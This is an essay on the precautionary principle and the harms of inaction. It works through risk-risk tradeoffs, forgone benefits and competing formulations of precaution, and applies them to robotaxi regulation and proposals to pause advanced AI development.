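# Precaution and the Harms of Inaction in AI: Risk-Risk Tradeoffs and Forgone Benefits

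## What a precautionary rule is and what it can cost

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is real. A precautionary rule is any rule that applies this idea by calling for restraint. The principle developed in environmental policy. Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* recounts that West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and that versions have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Part of the principle's appeal comes from past failures to act early. Tanja Rechnitzer's *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it damaged the lungs, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe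 harm.

Critics reply that restraint also harms people. A rule that keeps a dangerous product off the market also prevents any good it would have done, and people may turn to a worse substitute. The same dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where the harms people fear range from biased decisions to human extinction, and the benefits they hope for include new medicines and safer roads.

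Driverless taxis, which AI systems steer, are a small and fairly well-documented case. In Washington, D.C., a bill to let companies run them failed when a city council committee split 3–3. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece in the magazine Reason, cites two findings to criticize that outcome. Waymo, a leading operator, analyzed more than 271 million miles driven without a human and reported 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have over comparable distances. Waymo was judging its own product, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. If these figures hold in Washington, keeping the cars out will result in injuries and deaths that they would have prevented.

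Allowing robotaxis can also lead to deaths if they delay emergency crews. A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator told operators that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that in September the council called for more local control over the taxis and asked the airport authority to ban them from the airport. Waymo called the resolution premature and pointed to its safety record.

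Researchers can count crashes per mile, but the harm from delays is harder to measure because a ten-minute delay may kill one patient and make no difference to the next. The Washington bill would also have capped the fleet at 800 vehicles citywide, so even an excellent safety record would have prevented only a limited number of crashes at first. By Ibrahim's account, the bill failed mainly because councilmembers worried about drivers' jobs, not safety. The lost safety benefit, whatever its size, is the same whether a city says no out of caution or for some other reason.

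### Target risks, countervailing risks and forgone benefits

Suppose a city bans driverless taxis because they might delay ambulances. Ambulance delay is the *target risk*, the risk the city wants the precaution to reduce. If the taxis were already on the road, as they are in San Diego, their passengers would go back to human drivers, and injuries would rise, based on the figures above. That increase is a *countervailing risk*, a risk that the precaution itself creates or increases. A choice in which lowering the target risk raises a countervailing risk is a *risk-risk tradeoff*.

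If the taxis had never arrived, as in Washington, a ban leaves the number of crashes where it was rather than raising it. The city loses a *forgone benefit*, a good that the precaution prevents or delays. The people hurt in those crashes suffer *harms of inaction*, which continue because nobody built, allowed or used the thing that would have prevented them.

So the same broken leg can count as a countervailing risk or as a forgone benefit, depending on whether the taxis or the ban came first. The word "inaction" is also used in two ways. In environmental debates it usually means a government's failure to regulate, as happened with asbestos. Critics of precaution use it to mean the failure to build or permit something useful.

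### The parts of a precautionary rule

Precautionary rules vary widely, but philosophers who analyze them keep finding the same three parts. Daniel Steel calls these parts a "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*: a harm condition (the trigger), a knowledge condition (the standard of evidence) and a recommended precaution (the remedy). Two of his sample precautionary rules would produce very different policies. One bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. The other applies only where there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then calls for a substitute if a feasible one exists.

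A rule's trigger is how serious a feared harm must be for the rule to apply. Some rules cover any threat to health or the environment, others only damage that is serious or irreversible, and a few only catastrophes. A low trigger can cover many ordinary activities. For example, a city that restricted every vehicle that might ever delay an ambulance would have to restrict delivery vans.

The standard of evidence sets how much anyone must know before the rule applies. It can range from a bare possibility to a scientifically plausible mechanism to near proof. Rechnitzer explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy why regulators might set a lower standard than scientists do. Scientists guard mainly against false positives, since a wrong claim that two things are connected distorts later work. For a regulator, the worse mistake may be to believe that a dangerous substance is safe. Toxicologists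 already apply this kind of caution when they set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The downside of a lower standard is more *regulatory false positives*, or regulation of dangers that turn out to be absent or minor.

The remedy is what the rule tells people to do, and a ban is only one possibility. California's new law on driverless taxis leaves them on the road. It sets penalties for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and it requires each operator to provide a local contact who can help clear an obstruction. (Thirty minutes is a long time for someone in an ambulance, and the law takes effect only in July 2028.)

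The harm precaution can do depends largely on this third piece. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* illustrates this with a regulator who has today's scientific knowledge and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator could reasonably refuse because of what burning coal would do to the climate, but refusal would also have meant forgoing industrialization and the escape from general scarcity that came with it. The OECD suggests that the regulator could instead run small pilots, or approve the engine and review its effects at fixed intervals.

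Remedies of that sort also have the advantage of producing evidence. The economist Alan Randall, whose work Rechnitzer summarizes, argues that the more people are likely to learn about a threat from a remedy, the less evidence they should need before using it. The fleet cap in the Washington bill could have limited the damage if the cars did badly while showing how they behaved on the city's streets.

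The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorts precautionary rules into four types, which Sunstein reproduces. The right-hand column applies each of them to the taxis.

| Type of rule | What it requires | Applied to driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | The city may fine operators for blocking ambulances before anyone proves that a patient died of the delay |
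| Margin of safety | Limits sit below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | The city licenses fewer taxis than the number at which hold-ups began |
| Best available technology | Those responsible must use the best technology available unless they show that there is no appreciable risk | Every taxi must carry the best siren detection on the market |
| Prohibitory | The activity stops unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | No taxis run until operators show that they will not hold up ambulances |

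### The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement

Scholars have counted at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle, according to the OECD. The two texts that come up most often define it differently.

The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage," which is a fairly high threshold, and says governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. The principle removes one excuse for delay but doesn't require any particular action. A government that did nothing because the available measures cost too much would still comply.

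That makes the Rio text easy to accept, and some critics regard it as trivial. Sunstein considers rules of this kind a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof before accepting regulation. Rechnitzer thinks this understates their value, since in many historical cases officials had some evidence of harm and opponents of regulation used the lack of final proof to hold off action.

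The second text came out of a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998, where 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on a statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives it in full. Under the statement, precautionary measures "should be taken" against any threat of harm to human health or the environment. The threat does not have to be serious, and scientists do not have to have fully established cause and effect. The statement does not mention cost, and it holds that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof."

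How demanding this is depends on what the proponent has to prove. Rechnitzer calls it a misconception that proponents must show safety with absolute certainty; on her reading, they must show it to some threshold, which someone has to set. The conference organizers put it more strongly, writing that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness." Other advocates have gone further. The president of Friends of the Earth told the US Senate in 2002, in testimony Sunstein quotes, that where the risk of damage is significant but uncertain, activities should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. A rule that bars an activity until its proponent shows it to be safe is a *strong version* of precaution.

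One practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the proponent, whatever the threshold, is that it gives companies a reason to study their products. A company may prefer not to look if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Waymo could offer its driverless taxis' 271 million miles as evidence about crashes, but it has weaker evidence about ambulances. It told the San Diego council that it had trained nearly 300 local first responders, which doesn't show how often its cars still get in the way.

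The Wingspread Statement requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action," a requirement that gets less attention than it should. "No action" here most naturally means not carrying out the activity, and an honest examination of that option would have to include what people lose by it. The European Commission's 2000 guidance makes this explicit by calling for an examination of the benefits and costs of both action and lack of action. Two of the best-known statements of precaution therefore leave room for harms of inaction on paper, though regulators may not count them in practice.

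### Two groups and what they ask for

Two groups call for precaution about AI. *Present-harms critics* prioritize harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They typically ask for bans or tight limits on particular uses, and police use of face recognition is the standard example. *Catastrophe-focused advocates* prioritize preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by advanced AI. They typically ask for a pause in building more powerful systems, or for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some would lift the prohibition only once there is good reason to think such a system is safe, which is a strong version of precaution.

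The three parts of a precautionary rule help show how these requests differ. Present-harms critics can point to people whom AI systems have already harmed. Their evidence is comparatively strong and their remedies are narrow. A ban on police face recognition, for example, gives up the benefits of that use, such as identifying a suspect sooner, but does not affect medical AI. Catastrophe-focused advocates worry about something that has never happened, and they rely on the size of the possible harm to make up for weaker evidence. Their remedy is broad, and a system too dangerous to build might also have been good at designing drugs. A general pause could therefore forgo much larger benefits, which are also much harder to estimate.

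Many people have both concerns. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas, lists discriminatory data, mass unemployment and "potentially apocalyptic consequences" in a single sentence about AI. The two labels describe which concern a person puts first, and plenty of people would support both a face recognition ban and a pause.

### Two objections that are easy to confuse

The same Ethics Unwrapped essay concludes that the precautionary principle probably offers little help with AI. Drawing on Sunstein, it calls the principle incoherent. It supports this by saying that rules to restrain AI would deprive society of benefits such as faster vaccine development, but that is a separate objection from incoherence.

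One objection is that precaution gives no guidance at all. Sunstein specifies that this is his objection to the strong version, since every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk that the rule would forbid. Applied to driverless taxis, such a rule would forbid the city both to license them, because of the ambulances, and to refuse them, because of the crashes they would prevent. The objection is about logic, so we can assess it without knowing how many crashes the taxis prevent, and a defender can answer it by writing a rule that does not contradict itself.

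The other complaint is that precaution gives clear guidance, but following it does too much harm. Under the rule, the city refuses the taxis, and people die in crashes that could have been avoided. The force of this complaint depends heavily on the size of the risks and benefits. A defender might answer that the forgone benefits are small, that the target risk is larger, or that a less restrictive remedy such as California's would deal with the ambulance problem and keep the safer cars.

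A rule applied in one way cannot both recommend nothing and recommend something too expensive, so critics who want to make both complaints need to direct them at different uses of the rule. The charge of paralysis fits when someone applies the rule evenly to every risk, including the risks of the precaution itself, and the charge of excessive cost fits when regulators consider only the target risk.

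## Does a precautionary rule forbid its own measures?

In a 2003 law review article, Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. As he defines it, regulators must act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility to count, but once it does, there is a presumption in favor of strict controls.

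His argument that such a rule "leads in no direction at all" has four steps:

1. The rule bars any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown the step to be safe.
2. Allowing an activity might cause serious harm, and so might restricting it.
3. Nobody has shown either step to be safe.
4. The rule therefore bars both, along with any compromise that carries some of the same risks.

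Sunstein gives several examples of how a restriction can cause harm. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal. The expense of a regulation may also do harm, because compliance leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate is that every $7.25 million spent causes one death. At that rate, a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year, could have caused almost 30 deaths through its expense while saving as few as five lives.

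Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimate, and other researchers dispute it. But a strong precautionary rule requires regulators to act even on disputed evidence, so the estimate is enough to make the rule count against the arsenic limit.

The argument also applies to AI. Suppose a government is deciding whether to pause the training of more powerful AI systems. Letting the work continue might end in catastrophe. A pause might delay a cure that would have saved many lives, or let a less careful developer abroad take the lead. Nobody has shown that these harms won't happen, so a strong rule that covers both decisions forbids both. It also forbids a licensing scheme that slows the work without stopping it, since some risk of each harm remains.

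The argument requires only that pausing AI development and continuing it both meet the rule's low threshold, so it doesn't imply that a pause is as dangerous as continuing. For the same reason, it gives a government no grounds for continuing. Using it against a pause would also take evidence about how large the risks are.

### Why the rule still seems to give advice

Many people find the strong version useful, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that they find it useful because they apply it to some risks and overlook the rest. He describes five habits of mind that influence which risks people overlook.

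One is loss aversion: people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. In experiments, people who received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not received one. The harm a new product does feels like a loss, while the good it would have done is only a gain that never arrived. (Loss aversion also feeds status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.)

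Many people also believe that nature is basically safe and that danger comes from human interference. But in one survey, 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the claim that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than synthetic ones. Someone who assumes that nature is benign will look for the risks of a pesticide but not those of farming without it.

The "availability heuristic" is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and less as the memory fades. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor made many Americans wary of nuclear power, while France, which had no such experience, never developed a strong movement against it. Deaths from coal burned in place of nuclear power are harder to picture.

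Strong emotion can also lead people to ignore probability. In one study, participants said what they would pay to avoid an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent, which is about what an economist would expect. When the experimenters replaced the penalty with a painful electric shock, the median answer rose only from $7 at a 1 percent chance to $10 at 99 percent.

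Sunstein considers neglect of side effects the most important habit. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region by choosing among measures such as drilling wells or immunizing children. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused calamities, for example by adding cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. Those who did well either took small, reversible steps or worked out the full set of effects beforehand.

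These findings help explain how someone could use a contradictory rule without noticing the contradiction. They don't show that the risks people do notice are small, and some of the same habits can work against caution. Sunstein grants that people are often unrealistically optimistic and that officials may neglect dangers beyond the short term. He also notes that people ignore probability when they are hopeful, which is partly why lotteries succeed. A vivid promise that AI will cure cancer, like a vivid extinction scenario, could distract people from asking how likely it is.

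### Whether anyone holds the strong version

Defenders of precaution can reply that Sunstein is attacking a rule nobody follows. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) consider an extreme reading of the principle that forbids you both to take tomorrow off work and to go in, because either might start a world war through some freak chain of events. They answer that they have found no authoritative statement of the principle that demands precaution without any evidence of a hazard.

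That rules out the extreme reading but doesn't answer Sunstein's argument, because the version he attacks already requires some scientific plausibility. He also believes that many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters accept that version, and some texts support him. Besides the Friends of the Earth testimony to the Senate, he cites the declaration of a European conference on protecting the seas, which stated that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

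A more promising reply is that these texts demand proof of safety from people who want to carry out an activity, and a government's decision to restrict an activity arguably isn't itself an activity. If the rule covers only activities, it never forbids its own measures. But regulators could then ignore anyone the restriction harms. This reply therefore answers the charge of paralysis but leaves defenders more exposed to the complaint that precaution does too much harm.

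Sandin and colleagues think the precautionary principle should apply to precautionary measures as well, and they blame harmful precautions on decisions that are framed too narrowly. A regulator who considers only the dangers of pesticides may ban them in a poor country and cause crop failures and famine. The regulator could make the same mistake with a cost-benefit analysis that left out food supply.

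They also point out that a precautionary rule may require a precaution or merely permit it. Sunstein's argument works only against rules that require or forbid something. A rule that allows a government to restrict AI before anyone has proof of danger also leaves it free not to, so it cannot paralyze anyone. The argument doesn't work against the Rio Declaration either, because the declaration requires no particular action.

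### Thresholds that screen out one side

Sunstein's argument also assumes that the risks of allowing something and the risks of restricting it are both serious enough to trigger the rule, which may not hold if the threshold is higher. Sandin and colleagues suggest combining precaution with a *de minimis* rule, under which regulators ignore any risk whose probability falls below some cutoff. Their example is an imaginary food dye that gives a person a 1 in 10^19 chance of cancer over a lifetime. If all eight billion people on Earth ate it, the chance of even one extra cancer would be less than one in a billion. To apply the cutoff, a regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below it.

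A threshold of severity can also keep a precautionary rule from forbidding its own measures. If a rule applied only to threats of human extinction, continuing to build more powerful AI might trigger it, but delaying a cancer drug would not, however many people died waiting. The rule could then recommend a pause in AI development without also forbidding one.

This works only if the pause itself doesn't threaten extinction. A critic could argue that a pause would let a reckless developer take the lead and build a system that kills everyone, or that it would leave humanity without the tools to survive some other disaster. If a coherent story is enough to trigger the rule, these stories trigger it too, and the rule again forbids both pausing and continuing.

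So the rule also needs a standard of evidence, one that applies equally to the dangers of AI and the dangers of restricting it. A government can't accept a theoretical argument that AI might escape human control and then insist on historical data before considering the dangers of a pause. Whether the dangers on each side meet the standard is then a question of fact, and the answer may differ for a worldwide ban and a six-month delay in one country.

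### Safer alternatives and Steel's consistency test

Sunstein's examples mostly present two bad options, but there are often others. A country worried about both reactors and coal smoke could build solar plants. Sunstein mentions this possibility but adds that such alternatives raise problems of cost and feasibility. A strong precautionary rule would block many of them anyway, because it requires proof of safety that few large projects can offer. An alternative helps mainly if the rule lets decision-makers compare options and choose a safer one.

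Steel's version of the precautionary principle requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat. Part of proportionality is consistency, which means that a precautionary rule must not recommend against the measure it is used to justify. A regulator first fixes the level of harm and the standard of evidence, then checks each proposed measure against them. If the evidence that a measure would itself cause that level of harm meets the same standard, the regulator has to look for another measure. Steel also asks for efficiency, so when several measures pass, the regulator should prefer the less costly ones.

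A precautionary rule could call for restraint whenever there is a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Such a rule might forbid a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI that governments were ready to enforce by bombing data centers, because the bombing could plausibly lead to a major war. It might allow a temporary pause that the leading countries agreed to and could verify, though someone would have to check the pause's side effects too.

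Steel also argues that the charge of paralysis applies to a policy of regulating only after scientists have proved harm. Such a policy can leave a government waiting for as long as the scientists disagree, so it fails one of his requirements, that decision-makers avoid rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyze.

### Choosing the option with the best worst case

Some defenders of precaution drop the demand for proof of safety and compare worst cases instead. Their rule, which decision theorists call maximin or minimax, is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule cannot forbid every option, because at least one option always has the least bad worst case.

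Sunstein thinks this rule is sometimes sensible when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, but he has several reservations about using it to defend the precautionary principle. It is a different principle, and people should debate it under its own name. It may also distort priorities, because the less anyone knows about a hazard, the worse its worst case looks, and regulators could put most of their effort into the dangers they understand least. And uncertainty often shrinks with time, so paying for research may be better than reacting to the worst case now.

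In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions under which the rule is reasonable. The first three come from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have little or no reliable information about probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes the freak chains of events that Sandin and colleagues made fun of.

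A pause in AI development meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and estimates of its probability vary so widely that many people would call them unreliable. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might be content to wait ten years for better medicine, but someone with a fatal disease would care a great deal about the delay. The realism condition is also open to dispute, both for pausing and for continuing. If extinction is a realistic outcome of either choice, the worst cases are equally bad and the rule favors neither.

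*There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses precautionary practices in navigation to argue that people take precautions in many ways, and that nobody can rank them on a single scale from weak to strong. If that is right, Gardiner's conditions describe one kind of precaution among several, though they could still be good conditions for the cases they fit.

There is also disagreement about why worst cases deserve special attention. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two possible reasons. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting when the probabilities are unclear, while risk avoidance is the view that bad outcomes should get extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The article argues that risk avoidance gives the precautionary principle a better foundation.

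In Sunstein's example of risk avoidance, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble loses slightly less on average ($19.80). By the same reasoning, someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly 5 percent could still defend a pause whose expected losses seemed greater than those it would prevent. Under Gardiner's conditions, that person could not use the worst-case rule because they would know too much about the probability.

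Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong version, later accepted a limited rule of this kind. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which regulators cannot assign probabilities. He wanted regulators who used it to consider costs and to check whether their precautions created catastrophic risks of their own.

### Peterson's proof and the trouble with absolute priorities

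Martin Peterson co-wrote the 2002 defense of precaution with Sandin, but in 2006 he published *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He sets out conditions that he thinks any reasonable way of making decisions should meet, then proves that a precautionary rule for potentially fatal decisions cannot meet them all. This differs from Sunstein's argument that precaution rules out every option.

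Under the version he starts with, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should choose the one less likely to do so. One of his conditions is balancing, which means roughly that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can make up for a lower chance of a good one. But a rule that always puts avoiding the fatal outcome first doesn't allow this tradeoff. Such a rule would reject a medical AI system that cured a common cancer but raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. A person who accepted balancing might think the cure was worth the risk.

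Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies by disputing Peterson's premises. He argues that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough and that his formulation doesn't properly capture the precautionary principle. He questions the balancing condition too, since some harms may be so different in kind that no exchange rate between them exists. He also notes that people use the principle in several roles, including selecting an action and setting general conditions on how people choose. Peterson's proof is about the first role.

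The balancing condition seems to be the main point of disagreement. Someone who believes that no benefit could justify any increase in the risk of extinction must reject it, and so must also turn down the cancer cure. People who think extinction is enormously but not infinitely bad can accept the condition and still be very cautious, and most arguments for a pause require only this second view.

### The innovation principle

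Supporters of precaution about AI often argue that by the time scientists are certain about the dangers, it may be too late to avoid them. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, cites several calls for early action on these grounds. Opponents have answered with the innovation principle, which, like the precautionary principle, comes in weak and strong forms.

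The weak form began with a group of large European companies, which has argued since 2013 that European Union institutions should fully assess and address how any policy they consider would affect innovation. Some observers saw this as a lobbying effort to neutralize the precautionary principle. Read literally, though, it is mostly a request that officials count forgone benefits, which the European Commission's own guidance on precaution already recommends.

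A much stronger form appears in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argue that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. They draw on Adam Thierer, who promotes "permissionless innovation," the idea that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Thierer holds that society can deal with any problems later. Kaivanto calls Castro and McLaughlin's position a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution.

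If the innovation principle mirrors the precautionary principle, it may also forbid its own measures. A rule that bars any step that might block valuable innovation, unless someone has shown that it won't, would bar restricting AI. Applied to every step, the rule would also bar allowing AI, because a serious accident could turn the public against the technology and lead to much harsher laws, as Three Mile Island helped turn Americans against nuclear power. Sunstein also notes that strict rules sometimes push companies to invent cleaner technology, so a decision not to regulate can prevent some inventions.

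Thierer's version avoids the problem by requiring a compelling case only from people who want to restrict an activity, so when the evidence is unclear, the activity can go ahead. This is consistent, but treating the two sides differently needs a justification, as it does in a precautionary rule that covers only activities. Thierer's justification is that people can fix problems as they arise. This is plausible for driverless taxis that block ambulances, since a city can change the rules next month. It fails for irreversible harms, including those that catastrophe-focused advocates worry about.

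The contrast between speculative harms and concrete benefits is also of limited value. It suits products already in use, whose benefits researchers can measure, but the benefits of a system that nobody has built are as speculative as its dangers.

### Kaivanto's analysis of the two principles

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, concludes that a government could follow the weak forms of both principles at once, but not the strong forms. The strong forms rest on what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. Essentially the same issue divides Peterson and Boyer-Kassem. If one group won't accept any risk of harm and another won't accept any loss of innovation, no policy can satisfy both.

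For the weak forms he uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions on unreliable evidence. A regulator can make two mistakes: restricting a harmless technology (a regulatory false positive) or permitting a harmful one. The regulator compares their expected costs with this ratio:

R = (probability it is harmless × extra cost of wrongly restricting it) ÷ (probability it is harmful × extra cost of wrongly permitting it)

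"Extra cost" here means how much worse the mistake turns out than the right decision would have in the same circumstances. If a restriction creates countervailing risks, the new harm raises the top of the ratio and lowers the bottom, which weakens the case for restricting.

The regulator also needs to know how well scientific tests separate harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this with a number, d′. A d′ of zero means the tests are no better than a coin toss. In the simplest version of his model, test scores average zero for harmless technologies and d′ for harmful ones, and the scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator should restrict whenever the score is above:

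x* = (ln R ÷ d′) + (d′ ÷ 2)

Suppose wrongly permitting an AI system has ten times the expected loss of wrongly restricting it, so R is 0.1. With poor tests (a d′ of 0.2), the cutoff is about −11.4. Practically every score will be above that, so the regulator should restrict the system whatever the tests show. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with the weak precautionary principle. With the same tests and an R of 10, the cutoff is about 11.6 and practically no score will reach it, so the regulator should give a green light. With good tests (a d′ of 2) and an R of 0.1, the cutoff is about −0.15. About 56 percent of harmless systems and 98 percent of harmful ones would score above that, so the result matters and the regulator has reason to wait and monitor, which is an amber light.

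In this model, precaution and permission are two possible results of the same calculation, so the regulator doesn't have to choose a principle beforehand. The example also shows how much the policy depends on the estimated costs when the science is weak, since the same poor tests led to opposite policies when the cost ratio was reversed. Kaivanto therefore expects polarization if people stop trusting the science altogether. Each group will then act on its own view of the costs, and one will demand no restrictions while the other wants AI development shut down.

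A regulatory sandbox can help with the middle cases. A company tests a product on a small scale for a limited time, usually about six months, while a regulator watches. The small scale limits the harm from either mistake, and the company and the regulator both learn from the test. Britain's medicines regulator started one for medical AI devices in 2024.

Kaivanto doesn't think this approach extends to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many other products. They have so many possible uses, some of them malicious, that no regulator could list the costs needed for the calculation. He also concedes that opposing interest groups will dispute the numbers even for narrower products. His analysis is therefore more useful for assessing a medical device or a particular use of face recognition than for assessing a pause in building more powerful AI.

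### Which versions survive

The strong version of the precautionary rule fails as a general guide if it applies to everything a government could do, including imposing restrictions. Almost any restriction could plausibly cause serious harm, and hardly anyone can prove that it won't.

A strong rule that applies only to new activities can be logically consistent, but its supporters have to explain why harm from an activity should count when harm from restricting it does not. They might argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or that the people who profit from a risk should have to justify it. Those are moral claims, and Sunstein's argument doesn't refute them.

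Rules with thresholds also avoid contradicting themselves if they hold the activity and the precaution to the same standard and only one of them crosses the threshold. The best-worst-case rule avoids it under Gardiner's conditions, as does Steel's approach of testing each precaution against the rule that recommends it. A proposal to prohibit superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe could take any of these forms. It would contradict itself only if there were comparable evidence that the prohibition could also lead to catastrophe.

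Sunstein expected any repaired version to be much less distinctive and to increasingly resemble an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. This describes Kaivanto's version, which compares costs throughout, better than it describes Gardiner's and Steel's. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* groups those two with rules that can recommend caution even when standard cost-benefit analysis recommends going ahead, and it raises objections to such rules. Their defenders have to show that the extra caution is worth the harm it does, so they need to know how much harm precautions do.

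## How one precaution creates another risk, and how often

In 1997 the US Department of Transportation reported that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives since the 1980s and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener compares such deaths to iatrogenic injuries, which are injuries caused by medical care. He considers it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation did more good than harm, and he doesn't think regulation usually backfires. But he thinks regulators could have done much better by paying attention to side effects.

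### Four types of tradeoff

*Risk vs. Risk*, a 1995 book edited by Wiener and John Graham, sorts risk-risk tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. Daniel Esty sets out the four possible combinations in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book.

| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
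| Risk offset | Same | Same | A vaccine gives some recipients the disease it should prevent |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A town chlorinates its water to kill microbes, which may raise its residents' risk of cancer |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A well-organized neighborhood keeps out an incinerator, and a less influential one gets it |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Cleaning up a toxic waste site protects the neighbors from cancer but exposes workers to accidents |

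The type of tradeoff affects how hard the decision is. The driver-side airbags are an offset, so a regulator can subtract 19 deaths from 1,500 lives saved. The passenger-side airbags are largely a transfer, because they protected adults and killed children. Many people would object to that exchange even though the airbags saved more lives than they took. In a substitution or a transformation, the regulator also has to compare different kinds of harm, such as cancer and a crushed hand.

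One precaution can create several of these at once. Graham argues in the book that American fuel economy rules made driving cheaper, so people drove more, which offset some of the reduction in pollution. The rules also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, whose occupants were more likely to die in a crash.

Wiener lists examples like these to show how common the problem is. He warns that he does not vouch for each one and that some of the claims are no doubt exaggerated. For instance, a clean-up job adds to a worker's risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the job he would otherwise have had.

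### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener represent the regulator's choice as a curve on a graph, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. The curve, which they call the risk protection frontier, joins the best combinations society can achieve with its resources. They adapted it from a curve economists use to show how much of one good a country must give up to produce more of another.

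Suppose an airbag inflates hard enough to save many adults but kills some children. Making it weaker would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults, so it is a move along the frontier. The graph doesn't show whether a regulator should make that move, because the answer depends on how she values the lives on each side.

A "smart" airbag would save more adults and kill fewer children. Graham and Wiener call an option that reduces both risks at once "risk-superior". Until someone invents such an airbag, the regulator still has to choose between the strong airbag and the weak one.

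Sometimes a better policy can reduce both risks without a new invention. For example, putting children in the back seat keeps them away from the front airbag, which can stay at full strength for adults.

### Side effects and the cost of regulation

The deaths in Sunstein's arsenic example came from the rule's expense. Wiener distinguishes such harm from countervailing risk. He compares the health damage from lost income to triage, in which a hospital that treats one patient has less time for another. A countervailing risk is like a drug's side effect, which would occur even if the hospital had an unlimited supply of the drug.

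One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the harm would remain if the precaution were free. Insulating a house can trap polluted air indoors even when it saves the owner money, so the polluted air is a countervailing risk. The deaths in the arsenic example would not occur if the water companies got their equipment for free.

The distinction matters because agencies have long counted the costs of their rules in dollars. An analyst who converts those dollars into deaths and calls the result a risk-risk tradeoff has only restated the same cost in another unit, and may still overlook a risk the rule creates directly, such as worse air inside a house.

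### Why regulators neglect side effects

Wiener argues that few officials feel the full consequences of their decisions, because governments divide up the work. This gives officials less reason to weigh both risks. Each agency has its own target risk, and the harm it causes is often someone else's responsibility. Clean air rules can lead factories to put their pollution into water or landfills instead. A ban on asbestos reduces cancer but also removes an excellent material for brake linings, and the agency that bans it isn't responsible for road deaths.

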